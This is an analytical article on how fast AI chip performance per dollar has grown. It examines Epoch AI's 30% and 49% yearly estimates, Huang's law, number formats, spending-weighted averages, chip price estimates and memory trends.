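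Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to Epoch weighting chips equally and treating tensor cores separately. A rough calculation suggests that the treatment of tensor cores could account for most of the gap in FP16 speed growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues say FP16 hardware and tensor cores together raised speed about tenfold. Spread evenly over the 18 years of data, that adds 14% a year, but a jump near the middle of the period can raise a regression's growth estimate by up to one and a half times as much. Without the jump, their estimate would fall from 62% a year to between 34% and 43%, a range that includes Epoch's 36%.

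An estimate of what AI developers have gained per dollar since 2007 should include the jump, but a forecast should mostly leave it out because the growth it adds, like the 87% in the illustration, would not last.

The FP16 rate of 41% a year means a doubling about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. Hobbhahn guessed that effective growth was faster, which is clearly right for speed, but speed per dollar only about matched Moore's law. Adjusting for inflation would help his case slightly. Consumer prices rose roughly 2.5% a year over the period, so the rate in constant dollars would be about 44%.

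The rate rises to 50% a year for programs that can use sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 49% is close only by coincidence, because it uses a measure that excludes sparsity.

Memory per dollar improved far more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar. For data-centre hardware, memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar by about 8%, so they double in about eight and nine years respectively. For a program limited by how fast it can read memory, these rates are closer to the real improvement than any figure based on FLOP/s.

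Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss an estimate by the economist Martin Baily and co-authors that covers all classes of GPU but excludes tensor cores. Baily's team reported that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% rise in performance per dollar. But they also reported that speed rose by 23% a year and price fell by 1%, which implies a rise of only 24%, so someone may again have mistaken a rise in performance per dollar for a fall in price. Both figures are still roughly in line with the other FP32 estimates.

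### Why the study rejects Huang's law

In 2024, Nvidia presented a steeper version of Huang's law than the one in Epoch's 2022 comparison. Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s on the B200 of 2024. That is 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, based on just five chips or chip designs.

Much of the gain comes from changes in what Nvidia counted. Moving to FP4 accounts for a factor of four, and the B200's speed assumes sparsity, which adds another factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The B200 also joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and counting only one lowers the rate to 69%, close to the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16.

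They object mainly to using the law for prediction, since the number of bits can't keep falling. Their own FP32 series has a milder version of the same problem. From 2020 it uses TF32 speeds, so it counts a drop from 32 bits to 19 as progress within a single format. They also doubt that their own trends will continue at the same rates, because shorter formats and multi-part chips may soon bring diminishing returns.

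## How did Epoch's figure move from 30% to 49% a year between 2024 and 2026?

Epoch AI's 30% and 49% figures measure different things. In 2024, the group estimated how fast individual chips had improved, counting each model of chip once. In 2026, it estimated how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought in each quarter since 2023. The newer estimate uses different chips, a different kind of price, a different measure of speed and a much shorter period, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

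### The 2024 database and the 30% figure

Epoch AI (2024) released a database of machine-learning hardware on 23 October with over 100 GPUs and TPUs, and has since expanded it to more than 180. The database includes chips used to train notable AI models and others clearly built for machine learning. Speeds come from data sheets, and release prices partly from news coverage and price archives.

On the same day, Rahman put the growth in performance per dollar at about 30% a year, a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI applied this figure to leading AI chips in the post that introduced the database. It also said there that raw speed had grown by about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding more. If speed had grown by only 20% a year while speed per dollar grew by 30%, the average price would have had to fall by 8% a year, but Nvidia's flagship chips were getting more expensive.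 The 30% therefore probably includes some of the gain from tensor cores or shorter formats, or comes from a different set of chips.

According to its current description, Epoch AI prices leading data-centre chips by dividing the launch price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, by eight, so that each chip's price includes a share of the server and the links between chips. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, using October 2022, when Nvidia released the H100, as the base. Epoch may have changed the method since 2024.

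Performance per dollar can differ greatly depending on whether the price covers the server or only the chip. A DGX server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, launched at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. By 2023, a standalone A100 cost around $10,000. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in FP16. At server prices of roughly $25,000 per GPU for the A100 and $34,000 for the H100, the H100 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar. At the 2023 chip prices that Epoch used in 2026, it offers only about 1.3 times the performance per dollar, partly because the A100 had become cheaper by then.

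In April 2026, Epoch's site gave growth of 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years, with a 90% interval of 30% to 45%. That figure is known only from an aggregator's copy, and it is unclear how Epoch calculated it. By 5 November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of headline figures, gave 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

For the 49% figure, Epoch AI combined its estimates of chip sales with a price and a speed for each of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter Q, it calculated

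performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPP × units sold in Q) / Σ (price × units sold in Q)

where each sum runs over all the chips. The result is a spending-weighted average, in which a chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. This answers the criticism by Del Sozzo and colleagues that Epoch's earlier trends gave every chip equal weight.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second. In FP16 it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore doesn't rise when halving the bit length only doubles a chip's speed.

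The average rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly averages gives 49% growth a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45%.

Epoch's analysis starts in 2023 because its earlier sales data are sparse, and ends with 2025 because later data were incomplete. Those three years include only one large generational change, from Nvidia's Hopper chips (mainly the H100 and H200) to its Blackwell chips. Most Blackwell GPUs reach customers in GB200 systems or the upgraded version, GB300. The shares and averages below are calculated from Epoch's quarterly data, with the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

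| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

The average grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025 the move was mostly complete, and the average rose just 2.5% from the quarter before. The growth rate would have been much lower if the window had ended a year earlier, and the next generation of chips could bring another jump.

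### Better chips and different purchases

Epoch gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period. The GB200's score rises only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year, because its dollar price stays fixed while other prices go up. Nearly all the growth in the average therefore comes from changes in what people bought. A better chip starts to affect the average when people buy it, rather than when Nvidia announces it, and has a large effect once they spend billions on it.

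The average can also change without any chip improving, if buyers shift their spending between chips. Between the first and second quarters of 2023 it fell by 6%, even though the A100 and H100 each scored slightly higher. Buyers had spent a larger share of their money on H100s, which scored below the average at the time, and a smaller share on the group of other chips, which includes most of Google's TPUs.

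Export controls had a similar effect. The H20, a heavily downgraded Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, scores only about 0.3, and it accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025. The US government banned its export in April 2025, and by the third quarter H20 sales were close to zero. Between those two quarters, the average for all chips rose by 42%. Excluding the H20, it would have risen by 30%. The ban has little effect on growth over the full three years, because Nvidia sold no H20s in the first or last quarter of that period, but it makes the jump in 2025 look larger.

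These shifts belong in an estimate of how much computing power the industry gets for its money, but not in an estimate of how fast chip technology improves.

The growth rate also depends on how an analyst summarises the 12 quarters. Comparing only the first and last gives growth of 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the average was flat for six quarters and then climbed steeply. The line starts at about 0.71, below the actual 0.92, and ends at 2.14, so it triples while the average rises only 2.5-fold. Comparing whole years gives average growth of 53% a year, since chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024.

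### How much of the growth comes from FP4?

TPP removes the usual gain from shorter formats, but a chip still scores higher if its shortest format is unusually fast, which appears to help the GB300. At about $43,000, the middle of Epoch's price range, the GB300's score of 2.33 implies a TPP of roughly 61,000 trillion, which matches 15,000 trillion FP4 operations a second multiplied by 4 bits. In 8-bit formats it performs only about 5,000 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000 trillion. The GB200 gets the same score in both formats because its FP4 speed is exactly double its 8-bit speed.

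The right-hand column below shows the figures with the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed and everything else unchanged. Epoch has not published these figures, which are recalculated from its quarterly data.

| Measure | GB300 counted in FP4 | GB300 counted at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 performance per dollar, H100 = 1 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Average for the last quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 1.91 |
| Yearly growth from first to last quarter | 40% | 31% |
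| Yearly growth of the fitted line | 49% | 40% |

Counting at 8 bits lengthens the fitted doubling time from 1.7 to 2.0 years. One chip has this much influence because it accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter. AMD's newest chips may also score higher in formats shorter than 8 bits, but the recalculation does not adjust them because Epoch's quarterly data group them with other chips.

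Epoch AI uses the 8-bit convention in its sales data, where it rates chips by their fastest speed in formats of 8 bits or more. The better choice depends on the work. A developer who trains models in 8-bit or 16-bit formats gets nothing from the GB300's FP4 speed. A company that moves a finished model from 8 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a GB300 gets about 4.6 times as many operations per dollar, well above the 2.33 times calculated with TPP, although each operation is less precise.

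### Estimated prices and sales

Most of these chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid when each chip began shipping in volume from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. Its estimate for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, a range it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one. It added 10% to 20% to that range to get $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.

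Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing the company's reported revenue by the price per chip. A wrong price therefore causes an error in the estimated computing power sold, while total spending stays about right. If the GB300 cost $38,000, growth from the first quarter to the last would be 44% a year instead of 40%. At $49,000, it would be 37%.

One check suggests that Epoch's Blackwell prices may be too high. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's model gives 2.54 million. If overestimated prices explain the whole gap, Blackwell chips offered about 18% more performance per dollar than Epoch calculated. But Epoch may also have assigned too much revenue to the previous generation, or some of the GPUs may have been cheaper, slower versions.

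The published interval of 36% to 66% comes from bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly redraws the data and refits the line. It appears to reflect the scatter of the quarterly averages but not errors in the underlying prices or sales. Like the GPUs in the 2022 study, the 12 data points aren't independent, since neighbouring quarters include mostly the same chips.

Google and Amazon chips look especially cheap for a different reason. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, but Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI values their chips at what they pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e has slightly less computing power than an H100 by this measure, but Epoch values it at about $4,100, against $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. It therefore scores 5.9, although an outside customer couldn't have bought one at that price.

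Most of the price-performance gap between Google's chip and Nvidia's comes from differences in profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in a GB200 system, costs about $6,400 to make, and a TPU v6e $1,600 to $1,900. If both chips were priced at production cost, the TPU's advantage over the B200 would shrink from more than threefold to roughly 1.5-fold. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google or Amazon would therefore raise Epoch's average even if their chips delivered no more performance per dollar of production cost.

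So far this has mattered little, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending and 11% of computing power in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate is also not very sensitive to errors in these chips' sales figures. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of total Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Using the old total would have raised the average for the last quarter of 2025 by less than 2%.

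### Peak speed and the Inference Performance Index

Like Epoch's earlier estimates, the 49% is based on peak speed, so it doesn't reflect differences in software, memory and networking. It also covers chips sold, whether or not they have been switched on.

In autumn 2026, Epoch introduced the Inference Performance Index, which addresses some of this for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much inference with long inputs a chip can handle, relative to a GB300. Long inputs are typical of AI agents, which keep long records of what they have read and done.

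Epoch AI calculates the index from two stages of inference, prefill and decode, across four model designs. During prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to read the model and the stored context from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can go. The index covers theoretical speeds of 50 to 400 tokens a second for each request. It models what the hardware could do and is not based on measurements of working systems.

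Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Neither figure is per dollar, but if both cover the same chips, and therefore the same spending, agent capacity per dollar grew about 1.8 times as much as 8-bit computing capacity per dollar. Peak speed therefore understated recent progress for this kind of work. Over the longer run, peak speed would overstate progress, because memory per dollar grew more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar.

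### Older figures still in use

Epoch AI still publishes its older doubling time alongside the new one. Its overview of AI chips, updated on 18 November 2026, says that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell "continues this pattern". Its dashboard, updated on 5 November, gives 1.7 years. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because the older rate, 32% a year, is almost the same as the 31% a year between the first and last quarters when the GB300's performance is measured at 8 bits.

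The overview's seventeenfold gain in performance per dollar from the P100 to the H100 is too fast for a 2.5-year doubling and seems to mix number formats. With a sixfold increase in price, it implies that the H100 is about a hundred times as fast, but in FP16 the H100 is only about 52 times as fast. Comparing the H100 in an 8-bit format with the P100 in FP16 would account for the missing factor of two. In FP16 alone, performance per dollar rose about ninefold, doubling roughly every two years.

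Epoch AI similarly calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. Over nine years, that is an improvement of 49% a year, the same as the headline rate since 2023. The match is a coincidence, because the P100 had no tensor cores and the nine-year rate includes the one-time gain from adding them. Using 8-bit performance for the GB300 gives a rate of about 43%.

Our World in Data still charts Epoch's data in FP32, a measure on which the newest chips can look worse than the ones they replaced. Epoch AI lists the upgraded Blackwell GPU at 80 TFLOP/s in FP32, only about a fifth faster than the H100's 67. Epoch's 2026 estimate uses prices of about $43,000 for a GB300 and $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, so FP32 speed per dollar fell by 17%, without adjusting for inflation.
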